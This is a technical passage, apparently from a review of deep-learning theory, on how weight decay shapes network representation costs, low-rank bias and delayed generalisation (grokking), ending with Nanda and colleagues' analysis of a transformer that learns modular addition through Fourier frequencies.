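Here d is the number of inputs, c is a constant that depends only on d, and Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along each input axis. The Radon transform 𝓡 integrates a function over each hyperplane, and the norm adds up the absolute values of the results. Computed tomography (CT) uses the same transform to reconstruct an image from X-ray measurements along many lines. With one input, the formula reduces to the total variation of the slope.

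Under this measure, a function can change sharply and still count as simple if it does so across only a few hyperplanes. A companion theorem, which Parhi and Nowak first proved in a similar form, shows that for N training points in general position, at least one of the simplest fits uses at most N neurons. Widening the network beyond N neurons therefore does not produce a simpler fit.

Some shapes that look simple require a large weight norm. With two inputs, the function max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) is a pyramid on a flat plain. Its edges have finite length, whereas the bend of a single ReLU neuron continues forever. A network with one hidden layer can only approximate the pyramid, and over the whole plane its weight norm must grow without limit as the approximation improves. With a second hidden layer, five neurons compute the pyramid exactly. Four of them produce |x₁| and |x₂|, the fifth applies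 the outer ReLU, and the squared norm of the weights is 9.

### What depth adds

The easiest way to make such a network deeper is to put extra linear layers before the ReLU layer. The input weights then form a product of matrices. The results for linear networks apply to this product, so weight decay favours a low rank. If the product has rank two, the function depends on only two combinations of the inputs, however many neurons follow. Ongie and Parhi cite a proof that, as the number of linear layers grows, the cost approaches the function's index rank, which is the number of directions in input space along which the function varies.

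For deep networks with a nonlinear operation in every layer, there is no exact formula. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, studied the cost per layer, R(f)/L, as the number of layers L goes to infinity. He proved that the limit lies between two quantities that both generalise the rank of a matrix:

Jacobian rank ≤ lim R(f)/L ≤ bottleneck rank

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and the Jacobian rank is the largest rank this matrix has at any input. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number k such that the function can reduce its input to k numbers and then compute the output from those alone. A function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs whose outputs depend on only four intermediate quantities has a bottleneck rank of at most four.

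The upper bound comes from a network in which the first few layers compute the k numbers, the last few compute the output, and all the layers between them copy the k numbers unchanged. Copying takes k weights of size 1, so each of these middle layers adds k to the squared norm. In a very deep network almost all layers only copy, so the total is close to kL. Jacot conjectured that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

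For a network with a single output, both ranks are at most one, so the limit only distinguishes constant functions from non-constant ones. Even with many outputs, minimising the rank alone would generalise poorly, because a function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set. It projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then maps each point on the line to the correct output. Jacot proved that the global minimum of a sufficiently deep network is approximately of this kind, even when the true function has a higher rank. Linear networks do not have this problem, because a linear function whose rank is too low generally cannot fit the data.

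A function whose outputs lie along a single path needs larger weights as the number of training points, N, grows. The path has to pass through every training output, as in the travelling salesman problem. If the outputs fill a k-dimensional region, the length of the shortest such path grows like N^(1−1/k), so the function becomes very steep. The fit with the smallest weights can therefore be expected to have the right rank over a range of depths that widens as N grows.

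Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, expressed this trade-off as an expansion for large L:

R(f) ≈ L · R⁽⁰⁾(f) + R⁽¹⁾(f)

The first term is the rank-like limit multiplied by the depth, L. The second term measures irregularity. Where the Jacobian has full rank for that function, this term is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values. Suppose one fit has rank two and irregularity 10, and another has rank one and irregularity 40. Their totals are 2L + 10 and L + 40, so the rank-two fit has the smaller total below 30 layers and the rank-one fit has the smaller total above 30.

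Jacot's experiments partly support this picture. In the 2022 paper, a network with 13 layers learned a function of rank four with 50 inputs and 50 outputs from 500 examples, and the activations in its middle layers had approximately rank four. In the 2023 paper, the data had an optimal rank of two. Deeper networks reached lower ranks, but beyond 25 layers training failed and all weights went to zero. Jacot often found solutions whose rank was too high, but never one that fitted the data with too low a rank, although such solutions provably exist. He suggests that these low-rank solutions may be too steep or too narrow for gradient descent to find.

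The same paper proves that very deep networks with near-minimal norm form a bottleneck. In almost every layer, the weight matrix has R⁽⁰⁾ singular values close to 1, and the others shrink in proportion to 1/√L. The activations have the same low dimension if the network also satisfies a stability condition, which large learning rates help to enforce.

Low rank does not always require explicit weight decay. Jacot trained classifiers to separate four classes in a plane, and the shallow networks produced points where three classes met, while the nine-layer networks did not. Functions with bottleneck rank one typically have no such points. Removing weight decay hardly changed the class boundaries, which fits the known tendency of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, to favour small norms by itself.

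### The geometry of deep representation costs

For a network with one hidden layer, the representation cost behaves like a length. Doubling the function doubles its cost, and the cost of a sum is at most the sum of the costs. Ongie and Parhi worked out what remains of this for a ReLU network with L weight layers and unpenalised biases:

R(f + g) ≤ R(f) + R(g)

R(αf) = |α|^(2/L) R(f)

The first property follows from running the two networks side by side and adding their outputs, and the second from spreading the factor α evenly over the layers. With L > 2 and at least two inputs and two outputs, averaging two functions can produce one with a higher cost than either. In a four-layer linear network, for example, the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have a cost per layer of 1, while their average, diag(½, ½), has a cost per layer of 1.41. Deep networks therefore penalise mixtures in a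 way that no norm can, because the norm of an average never exceeds the larger of the two norms.

The functions with a finite penalty, together with their limits, form a quasi-Banach space, where the measure of size satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. Ongie and Parhi used this framework to show that a function with the smallest penalty always exists for a deep ReLU network with weight decay. For N training examples, a network whose hidden layers have at most N² neurons can compute one. At that width, penalising the weights is still equivalent to penalising the function, even if the search includes functions that a network can only approximate.

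They also proved that if networks of one depth can represent a function with a finite weight norm, networks of every greater depth can too. The pyramid shows that going from two weight layers to three lets networks represent more functions with a finite norm. As of their paper, nobody knew whether each further layer does the same, or whether Jacot's conjecture about the bottleneck rank is true.

### Low rank from stochastic gradient descent

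Unlike the results so far, an argument about single weight matrices in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) does not depend on reaching a minimum. In a fully connected layer, the loss gradient from one example has rank one because it is the product of a column of error signals and a row of inputs. A batch of B examples therefore changes the weights by a matrix of rank at most B. Over n steps, weight decay multiplies the old weights by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, so the current matrix is the sum of the shrunken old weights and the n most recent updates, whose combined rank is at most nB.

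If the norm of the matrix changes by a vanishing fraction per step late in training, then after dividing the matrix by its norm, it lies within a distance ε of a matrix of rank at most

B · log(2/ε) / (ηλ)

For a convolutional layer, the bound is larger by a factor equal to the number of image patches. The bound does not depend on the data, the initial weights or the width of the network. Galanti and colleagues checked the assumption about the norm in several networks, and it held.

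But the bound is far too loose to explain low rank in ordinary training. With a batch of 128, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, it allows a rank of about 7.7 million, while most weight matrices have at most a few thousand rows. Galanti and colleagues call the bound generally loose, and to bring it below the size of the matrix they used a layer 10,000 neurons wide, batches of six and an ε of at least 0.3, which permits an error of 30%. The argument also relies on plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which usually destroys the low rank of the update.

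The bound predicts the right trends. In Galanti and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the measured rank fell with stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches, and batch size had little effect on rank without weight decay. The link between low rank and generalisation is weaker. Networks trained with smaller batches had lower rank and better test accuracy, but batch size can affect generalisation in other ways, and the researchers describe the effect of low rank as marginal.

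In *Towards Better Generalization*, Chen, Yi and Yang (2024) obtained a much smaller rank for a two-layer ReLU network with a single output. If the gradient of the penalised loss is zero on every possible batch and the decay strength is constant, the first weight matrix has rank one. Their proof compares two batches that differ in only one example. Both gradients are zero, so the two differing examples must contribute the same loss gradient. Because this holds for every pair of examples, the weight matrix is a multiple of one shared gradient, which has rank one.

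This assumption is much stronger than it looks, because with ordinary data only the zero matrix satisfies it. Each example's gradient is the outer product of a column vector and that example's input, so two examples can have the same non-zero gradient only if their inputs are multiples of each other.

Chen and colleagues also prove an approximate version: if every batch gradient has norm at most δ, the matrix lies within 2Bδ/λ of a rank-one matrix, where B is the batch size. When they trained on Californian house prices with batches of 16, the gradient norms were mostly below 2 but reached almost 12. Even at λ = 1, a δ of 12 gives a distance of 384. A matrix with the dimensions they used and entries of around 0.1 has a norm of only about 26, so the bound would allow it to have any rank.

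Their measurements do show that strong weight decay lowers the rank. They computed the stable rank, a form of effective rank equal to the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. On the housing data, the stable rank was close to one at λ = 0.1 and above, but the matrix had almost full rank at 0.01 and below. On images of handwritten digits, the stable rank fell from about 600 to about 1 as λ rose from 0.00001 to 1. The theorem doesn't explain these results, but the ℓ1 penalty over neurons may, because it can leave a wide network with only a few distinct directions.

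### Cheap functions and simple functions

Most of these theorems describe the function that fits the data with the smallest weight norm, which training may not find. Jacot's deep networks never reached the rank-one fits that theory predicts at their global minimum, and missing those fits probably helped them generalise.

Even at the global minimum, a function with a low weight penalty may not be one that a person would call simple. Suppose a network with one hidden layer and one input receives a whole number from 1 to 100 and has to output 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. By the theorem of Savarese and colleagues, no fit has a lower penalty than joining the points with straight lines. The slope changes by 2 at each of the 98 interior points, so the penalty is 196. If coin flips decide the outputs instead, the slope changes by 1 on average at each interior point, and the expected penalty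 is about 98, half that of the odd-even rule.

If the network instead receives the last binary digit of the number, a single neuron computes the rule with a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore depends on how the input encodes the number as well as on the architecture. We can't tell from how simple a rule looks on paper whether weight decay favours the general solution to a task such as modular addition, because that depends on the particular network and its inputs.

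## Why does simplification come after fitting, and how long does it take?

Take a linear model with two weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example, x = (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1. The second input is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the training output and receives no gradient. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent with weight decay gives

w₁ ← w₁ − η(w₁ − 1) − ηλw₁

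w₂ ← w₂ − ηλw₂

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, each step multiplies the distance between w₁ and its final value by 0.8999 and w₂ by 0.9999. A hundredfold reduction takes about 44 steps for that distance and about 46,000 for w₂.

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ and w₂ starts at 1. The model's error on a new example is then about w₂x₂. After 1,000 steps the training error is almost zero, but the test error has fallen by only 18%. Dividing λ by ten would leave the fitting time unchanged but increase the 46,000 steps to 460,000.

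Boursier and colleagues write out the general linear case. If the training inputs have variance σ² along some direction in weight space, the distance to the final value shrinks as e^(−(σ²+λ)t), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. If the inputs do not vary along that direction, the distance shrinks only as e^(−λt), as Krogh and Hertz found. With a small λ, training therefore fits the data quickly and shrinks the rest of the weights slowly.

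### Two phases

In a nonlinear network, the directions that leave the training outputs unchanged depend on the current weights, so there is no fixed list of fitted and unfitted directions. But Boursier and colleagues proved that the same separation holds for gradient flow on a general smooth loss when λ is small.

In the fast phase, the weights follow the path they would have taken without weight decay. Over any fixed stretch of time, the difference between the two paths vanishes as λ goes to zero. The weights therefore arrive close to the point on the zero-loss set where unregularised training would have stopped.

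The slow phase takes place at times of order 1/λ. Measuring time in that unit, s = λt, turns the equation for gradient flow into

dθ/ds = −θ − (1/λ)∇L(θ)

For small λ the gradient term is extremely strong anywhere off the zero-loss set, so it holds the weights there. It cannot oppose movement along the set, where the loss stays the same. All that remains is the part of the decay that points along the set:

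dθ/ds = −P(θ)θ

Here P(θ) projects onto the directions tangent to the set at θ. The weights move in whichever of these directions reduces the norm fastest. Since λ no longer appears in the equation, it determines how quickly the weights move but not their path.

For each weight setting θ, the proof defines Φ(θ) as the point where unregularised training from θ would end. A step along the loss gradient leaves Φ(θ) unchanged, because the weights stay on the same path. Only weight decay changes Φ(θ), at a speed proportional to λ. Near the zero-loss set, θ almost equals Φ(θ), so the weights must move slowly along with it.

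To join the phases, Boursier and colleagues bound the early effect of decay by a multiple of λte^(ct), where c limits how fast the gradient can change. At time ln(1/λ)/(2c), this bound is of order √λ ln(1/λ), which goes to zero as λ shrinks. That time also grows without limit as λ shrinks, so the unregularised path has time to converge.

The result depends on whether one takes the limit of small λ or of long training first. In the two-weight model, lowering λ towards zero with the number of steps fixed leaves w₂ at its initial value of 1, but training for longer with λ fixed takes w₂ to zero, however small λ is. Boursier and colleagues identify late generalisation with cases where the two limits differ. So a decay too weak to visibly affect fitting can still determine where a long run ends.

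### Conditions on the theorem

The loss must be three times differentiable and regular enough to rule out endless oscillation, and the unregularised path must stay bounded. The local minima it reaches must form a smooth surface, and the loss must curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction off that surface. ReLU networks fail the first condition because they have sharp corners.

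Boundedness excludes classification problems in which the network can separate the classes. The cross-entropy loss is positive for all finite weights, so there is no zero-loss set to drift along. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights lowers the loss further, and unregularised training makes them grow without bound. This is a serious gap, since the tables on which researchers first described late generalisation were classification problems.

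The theorem also does not guarantee the minimum-norm solution. For small λ, training ends near a point where the norm is stationary along the zero-loss set. If the slow path leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, training ends close to that minimum, which may not be the global minimum that the results on representation cost describe.

Musat independently reached much the same account of the slow phase and gave a short proof that the network keeps fitting the training data throughout it. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss, so if the weights start the slow phase at a point θ₀ with zero training loss, the training loss can never exceed (λ/2)‖θ₀‖² afterwards. Musat also proved that close to the zero-loss set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the set, and the cosine of the angle between them is at most proportional to the distance from the set.

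To test the prediction about direction, Musat trained small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition and compared each update with the direction along the zero-loss set that reduces the norm fastest. The two matched most closely while the networks were generalising.

### A matrix and a curve

Boursier and colleagues tested matrix completion on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank three. They trained a product of two 20-by-10 matrices on half of the entries, with λ = 0.001, so that 1/λ is 1,000. By time 1 the training loss had collapsed and the product's singular values had settled at a high level. Around time 100, all but three began to decay towards zero, while the other three approached those of the true matrix. By time 10,000 the product matched the true matrix, including the entries left out of training.

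The nuclear-norm result for products of two matrices predicts this drift towards low rank. The decay also starts when expected, since a product of two factors that receive no gradient would have lost 18% of its size by time 100.

However, the two-phase theorem does not cover the end of this run. At a solution where the product and both factors have rank three, small changes to the weights can move the product in only 111 independent directions, too few for the 200 training entries to vary independently. The zero-loss set therefore need not be a smooth surface there. Boursier and colleagues exclude such degenerate points and leave them as an open problem. Musat proved that, for smooth networks, almost every dataset gives a zero-loss set without them, but the entries of a low-rank matrix are one of the exceptions because they have a simple structure.

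In another experiment, Boursier and colleagues trained a network with 100 ReLU neurons on ten points from a curve made of three ReLU neurons, again with λ = 0.001. They drew the initial weights from a distribution with a large variance of 4. The network fitted the points by time 1 but generalised badly. Its weight norm began to fall around time 1,000, and by time 100,000 it computed a function with few bends that was much closer to the true curve. This agrees with the result that when the penalty includes the biases, as it did here, the one-input fit with the smallest penalty has few bends.

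The theorem requires smoothness, so it does not apply to ReLU networks, but this experiment suggests that the result can hold without it. The two experiments also show that 1/λ sets only the unit of time, not how many units simplification takes. The matrix had reached its final state by 10/λ, whereas Boursier and colleagues show the simplified curve at 100/λ. On a curved zero-loss set, the drift slows wherever the pull of weight decay is nearly perpendicular to the set.

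### How the slow phase changes the first layer

In a deep network, shrinking the weights along the zero-loss set can change the features as well as the output weights. Musat derived how this works in a two-layer network with more hidden neurons than training examples. The derivation assumes that the second layer is always the best one for the current first layer. In the limit of small λ, this is the smallest second layer that fits the data exactly. The first-layer weights W₁ then descend the cost

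(λ/2) · [‖W₁‖² + tr(Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y)]

Y contains the correct answers. Each entry of K is the dot product of the hidden activations of two training examples, so it measures how similar their features are. The trace term is the squared norm of the second layer.

If two examples both have the answer 1, and their hidden activations have length 1 and dot product r, the trace term is 2/(1 + r). It equals 2 when the activations are perpendicular and approaches 1 as they become identical. Weight decay on the output layer therefore pushes the first layer to give similar activations to examples with the same answer. Both terms of the cost are proportional to λ, so here too λ determines the speed of the change but not its path.

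Musat simulated this equation for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden neurons and 70% of the number pairs as training data. The second layer fitted the training data exactly from the first step, but test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect only after about 2,000, or roughly 2/λ. Because the network had already fitted the data, all of that delay came from the slow phase. The simulation sets the second layer to its best value at every step, which ordinary training does not do, and the derivation covers only squared error.

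### From a kernel solution to a minimum-norm solution

The two-phase theorem does not specify what kind of solution the fast phase reaches. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, answered this for networks with large initial weights. Their networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. The weights start at αθ̄, where θ̄ is fixed and α is large, and the initial output is zero. The decay strength λ is small and falls as a power of α.

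Early in training, weight decay shrinks the weights to a size of about r = αe^(−λt) while their direction hardly changes. If δ is the small change in direction, the output is approximately

f(x) ≈ r^L · ∇f(x; θ̄) · δ

While r is large, a tiny δ is enough to fit the data, and the features ∇f(x; θ̄) stay fixed. Training is therefore lazy, even though decay may already have removed most of the weight norm. The factor r falls to 1 at time (ln α)/λ. After that, the network must change direction substantially to keep fitting the data, and this changes its features.

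Lyu and colleagues proved that this change of regime is short compared with the delay before it, although it may still take many steps. Their result applies to networks trained on regression tasks, in the limit of large α. For any small fraction c, the network at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ computes the kernel solution, the smallest combination of its initial features that fits the data. At some time between (ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, its weights are close to a point where the norm is stationary among all weight settings that fit the data.

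They proved a parallel result for classification, a case that the theorem of Boursier and colleagues does not cover. In classification, the network moves from the maximum-margin classifier on its initial features towards a maximum-margin solution for the network as a whole. The margin is how far the least certain training example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, relative to the size of the weights.

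Their clearest example is a rank-one multiplication table with 97 rows and columns, where each entry is proportional to the product of its row and column numbers. The training set contained 5% of the entries. In theory, the kernel solution fills the missing entries with zeros, except those that mirror known entries, while a minimum-norm solution can recover the whole table. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the training loss reached its minimum in about ten steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million. The formula (ln α)/(ηλ) gives 230,000 steps, a fair estimate for a result that assumes a very large α.

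They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, so 1/(ηλ) was five million steps. The network fitted its training data within a million steps but took about ten times as long to generalise. Larger initial weights or a smaller λ lengthened the delay. When λ was too large, training accuracy eventually collapsed.

Weight decay caused a late simplification in two classification tasks studied by Lyu and colleagues, but whether this improved generalisation depended on the data. In the first task, only three of 100,000 inputs mattered. A diagonal network first fitted its 256 training examples without generalising, then reached 100% test accuracy. The theory predicts this, because the late solution favours functions that use few inputs. For the second task, they constructed data that suited the early solution instead. The network reached 100% test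 accuracy at once, but much later its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing, an effect they call "misgrokking".

### A complete proof for ridge regression

Neither set of theorems fully proves late generalisation. Boursier and colleagues make no claim about test error, and Lyu and colleagues prove only that the late solution is a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. For matrix completion, Lyu and colleagues did prove that training eventually recovers the true matrix, but not how long this takes.

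Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, gave a complete proof for a simpler model, ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights. The model is a weighted sum of m fixed features and is trained on n examples, with m larger than n. The correct outputs are generated without noise by a "teacher" with weights θ* on the same features. The initial weights are random with variance ν².

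They defined t₁ as the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ as the first step at which the test error is at most c, for some c no smaller than ε. With high probability,

t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ηh)

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/s) + ‖θ*‖)²)] / (4ηλ)

Here b is the greatest length of a feature vector and θ₀ is the initial weight vector. The number h is the smallest non-zero variation of the training features along any direction, and s is the smallest variation of the features over all possible inputs. The proof also shows that the test error eventually falls below ε and stays there.

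The term (m − n)ν² is the typical squared size of the initial weights in directions that the training data do not constrain. The weights in these directions cause the test error, and only decay removes them. Lowering λ can make the delay arbitrarily long, because λ appears in the bound on t₂ but not in the bound on t₁. The scale of the initial weights matters much less, because it appears only inside logarithms.

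For Gaussian features, Xu and colleagues derived tighter bounds. With 100 examples, 1,000 features, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and error thresholds of 0.01, they give an upper bound on t₁ of about 1,500 steps, using a standard estimate for h, and a lower bound on t₂ of about 12,000 steps. Lowering λ to 0.00001 raises the lower bound on t₂ to about 120,000. In their experiments, the measured times changed with each setting as the bounds predict. A two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained showed similar trends when the correct answer was always zero.

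The proof shows that a long delay requires neither depth nor changing features. But because the features are given in advance, it can't explain how a network finds a rule such as modular addition. It also requires enough examples for a model with small weights to generalise, and this number grows as ‖θ*‖⁴/ε². Finally, it assumes that the teacher fits the data exactly. Xu and colleagues found that their methods don't work otherwise, because a very small λ may then prevent generalisation altogether. This agrees with Krogh and Hertz's earlier result that the best decay strength rises with the noise in the answers.

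### Which slow directions matter

Many of the weights that shrink slowly have no effect on the test error either. If the opening example had a third weight whose input was always zero, in both training and testing, that weight would decay exactly as slowly as w₂, but its decay would not change the model's outputs.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* makes this distinction precise for models that are linear in their weights. It divides weight space into three parts: directions that affect the training outputs, directions that affect only outputs on other inputs, and directions that affect no outputs. The training loss has no slowly decaying component. The slow part of the test loss comes entirely from the directions that affect only other inputs. The total weight norm is therefore an imperfect measure of progress, because some of its decline may not change the function.

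Late in training, the test loss in this theory differs from its final value by

Aρ^k + Bρ^(2k)

where k is the number of steps and ρ is slightly less than 1. B is never negative, but A can have either sign. If the true value of w₂ in the opening example is 0.5 rather than 0, the test error starts at 0.25 (for x₂ = 1), falls to almost zero after about 7,000 steps as w₂ passes 0.5, then climbs back to 0.25 as w₂ approaches zero. Weight decay helps in the long run only if the true function has little weight in the directions that the training data leave free.

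The value of ρ depends on the optimiser. Because momentum β amplifies coupled decay but not decoupled decay, ρ is about 1 − ηλ/(1 − β) in the coupled form, for weak decay, and 1 − ηλ in the decoupled form. The number of steps needed to shrink a weight that receives no loss gradient from q₀ to ε is then

Coupled: k ≈ (1 − β)/(ηλ) · ln(q₀/ε)

Decoupled: k ≈ 1/(ηλ) · ln(q₀/ε)

In the opening example with β = 0.9, coupled decay would reduce w₂ a hundredfold in about 4,600 steps, while decoupled decay would still take 46,000. Comparing delays at equal λ can therefore be misleading unless both runs use the same form of weight decay.

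The same paper tests the law on addition modulo 17, using a two-layer network with coupled decay and 158 of the 289 number pairs as training data. In one run, with β = 0.9, η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0003, training accuracy reached 100% after about 400 steps, and test accuracy reached 90% after about 10,500. The unit (1 − β)/(ηλ) is about 1,670 steps for this run, so generalisation took around six units. In a sweep over 27 combinations of η, λ and β, the time to reach 90% test accuracy was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes, where the theory predicts 1.

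This is good evidence for the scaling, but all runs shared one architecture, one set of initial weights and one data split, and the fit excluded runs that did not reach 90% in time. We also cannot identify the mechanism from the slope, because any explanation in which decay alone drives the weights after fitting implies the same proportionality.

A more detailed check was less successful. The test loss approached its final value at a rate of 0.00045 per step, fairly close to the 0.0006 predicted by the linear theory. But the slow component, measured along directions fixed at step 2,000, shrank several times more slowly than the test loss. The paper attributes this mismatch to features that kept changing during the run, which rotated the relevant directions, whereas the theory treats them as fixed.

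The derivation does not cover AdamW, for which Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, measured a similar law:

delay ≈ ln(V₀/V∗) / (2κηλ)

V₀ is the squared weight norm when the network has fitted its training data, and V∗ is the squared norm at which it generalises. For plain gradient descent, κ would be 1. In one-layer transformers trained on arithmetic tasks, κ was about 0.24, so the norm shrank about four times more slowly than the simple theory predicts. Truong and colleagues set κ and V∗ from one group of runs, then predicted the delays of 26 others with an average error of 17.7%. Those delays differed by a factor of up to 41. However, κ ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across four architectures, and they could not derive it from AdamW's settings.

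### Sudden jumps, dataset size and noise

In the linear theory the test loss declines smoothly, but published curves often show a long plateau and then a sudden drop. Part of the difference comes from plotting time on a logarithmic axis, as is common in this field. A quantity that decays as e^(−λt) is at 90% of its initial value at time 0.1/λ and 5% at 3/λ, so on such an axis it appears to stay flat and then fall. In the run on addition modulo 17, test accuracy rose from 50% to 90% between about 7,000 and 10,500 steps, which looks gradual on a linear time axis.

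Accuracy can also change faster than loss, because a prediction flips from wrong to right as soon as the correct answer scores higher than every other answer. If many test examples reach that point at about the same time, a smooth change in the weights produces a jump in test accuracy. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* does not prove this last step, from loss to accuracy.

The effect of the amount of training data is harder to explain. The delay in the original experiments was highly sensitive to it, but in the ridge-regression example above, going from 100 examples to 99 changes the bound on t₂ by less than 0.1%. The number of examples hardly affects how fast weight decay works. It may instead determine how far the weights have to move, or whether the solution with smaller weights is the one that generalises. The delay law takes both of these as given.

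These derivations also assume that each step uses the full training set, or that steps are vanishingly small. Noise from random batches can also push the weights along the zero-loss set, with the decay or against it, and so change the delay.

The law predicts an infinite delay at λ = 0. But the best-known run in the founding paper generalised without weight decay, so something else must be able to move the weights after they fit the data.

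## What changes inside a network between fitting and generalising?

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a network's weights to work out the algorithm it had learned for addition modulo 113. Their analysis shows what that network computes before and after the slow drift towards smaller weights, which the theory of the drift does not specify.

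The network was a transformer with one layer and 512 hidden neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, and each step used the whole training set. The optimiser was AdamW, with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy stayed low until about step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

### How the network adds

The algorithm places the numbers on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. At frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn, or about 45 degrees, past the one before. After 113 steps the angle has made exactly 14 full turns, so 150 and 37 land on the same point, as modular arithmetic requires. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles.

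The network's embedding matrix first turns each input symbol into a vector. The vector for the first number, a, contains cos(wa) and sin(wa) at a handful of frequencies, and the vector for the second number, b, contains cos(wb) and sin(wb) at the same frequencies. In the main run, the network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The attention layer and the hidden neurons then combine the two numbers through the standard trigonometric identities:

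cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Both lines contain products of two inputs, which a linear layer can't compute. Attention can approximate these products because it multiplies two quantities that each depend on the input.

For every possible answer c, the output layer computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

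The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights, so this step is only a weighted sum. This sum is the score for c, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

Finally, the network adds the scores from all its frequencies, because a single frequency can score a wrong answer almost as high as the correct one. The correct answer to 100 + 50 is 37, which frequency 14 gives a score of 1. But it also gives 45 a score of 0.998, since eight steps at that frequency make almost a full turn. Frequency 35 gives 45 a score of −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

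Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. They used a Fourier transform to split the output scores into waves of different frequencies. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, whereas deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When they kept only the parts of the hidden activations that the algorithm does not use, the loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same score. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, learned the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies.

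This solution has low rank. The matrix that turns hidden activations into scores could have a rank of up to 113, but ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, account for almost all of it, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. The matrix is also a product of two weight matrices, so weight decay on those two matrices acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

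Weight decay may also have influenced how the network uses attention. Two of the four attention heads form products of sines and cosines, while the other two just make the embedded values larger. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these last two compensate for weight decay keeping the embedding weights small. That would fit the theory of products, in which weight decay penalises a given size less when it is spread over several factors than when it is all in one.

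### Three phases of training

Once the final algorithm is known, the same Fourier transform can show how far it had developed at earlier points in training. Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures, which change gradually before the sudden change in test accuracy:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the output scores keep only a constant and the waves that the algorithm produces at the key frequencies. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
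- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when the scores lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. It is low while the network can fit the training data by memorising them.

In the main run, these measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
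| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the network removes the memorised solution, thousands of steps after the general algorithm has begun to form. Until then, the memorised solution adds noise to the scores on new pairs. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on other group operations, this noise severely limits the general algorithm until that algorithm becomes competitive with the memorised one. In the original experiment, keeping only the key frequencies improved accuracy even before the network had removed the noise itself.

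Weight decay has little visible role in memorisation, although Nanda and colleagues suggest that it limits how far memorisation can go. During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat while the sum of squared weights falls, as the theory of the slow phase predicts. They infer that weight decay probably drives this phase. During cleanup, the sum of squared weights falls more sharply, and they attribute the removal of the memorised solution to weight decay.

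With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight that receives no loss gradient shrinks about 3,000-fold over the 8,000 steps of circuit formation. This suggests that the memorised solution lasts so long because the loss gradient keeps rebuilding its weights. Once the general algorithm predicts the training answers well enough by itself, that gradient weakens, and decay can remove the memorising weights within a few thousand steps, which is consistent with the 4,600 steps that cleanup took.

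Both progress measures depend on the key frequencies, which differ between runs and are known only after training. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version that avoids this problem by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest. But it would still work only for modular addition.

### Training with less weight decay, or none

When Nanda and colleagues set λ to zero, the network did not generalise. Its excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that the general algorithm never formed. So in this setting weight decay seems necessary for circuit formation as well as for cleanup.

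Networks with stronger weight decay generalised earlier. Those with λ = 3 generalised before those with λ = 1, and those with λ = 0.3 generalised last. For addition modulo 53, where the table is much smaller, networks with λ = 1 never generalised, but networks with λ = 5 did.

Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay generalised late in all three runs at each of two dropout rates, 0.2 and 0.5, but those trained with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights never did. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the Fourier algorithm needs to be spread across many neurons, which dropout and weight decay encourage and the absolute-value penalty discourages.

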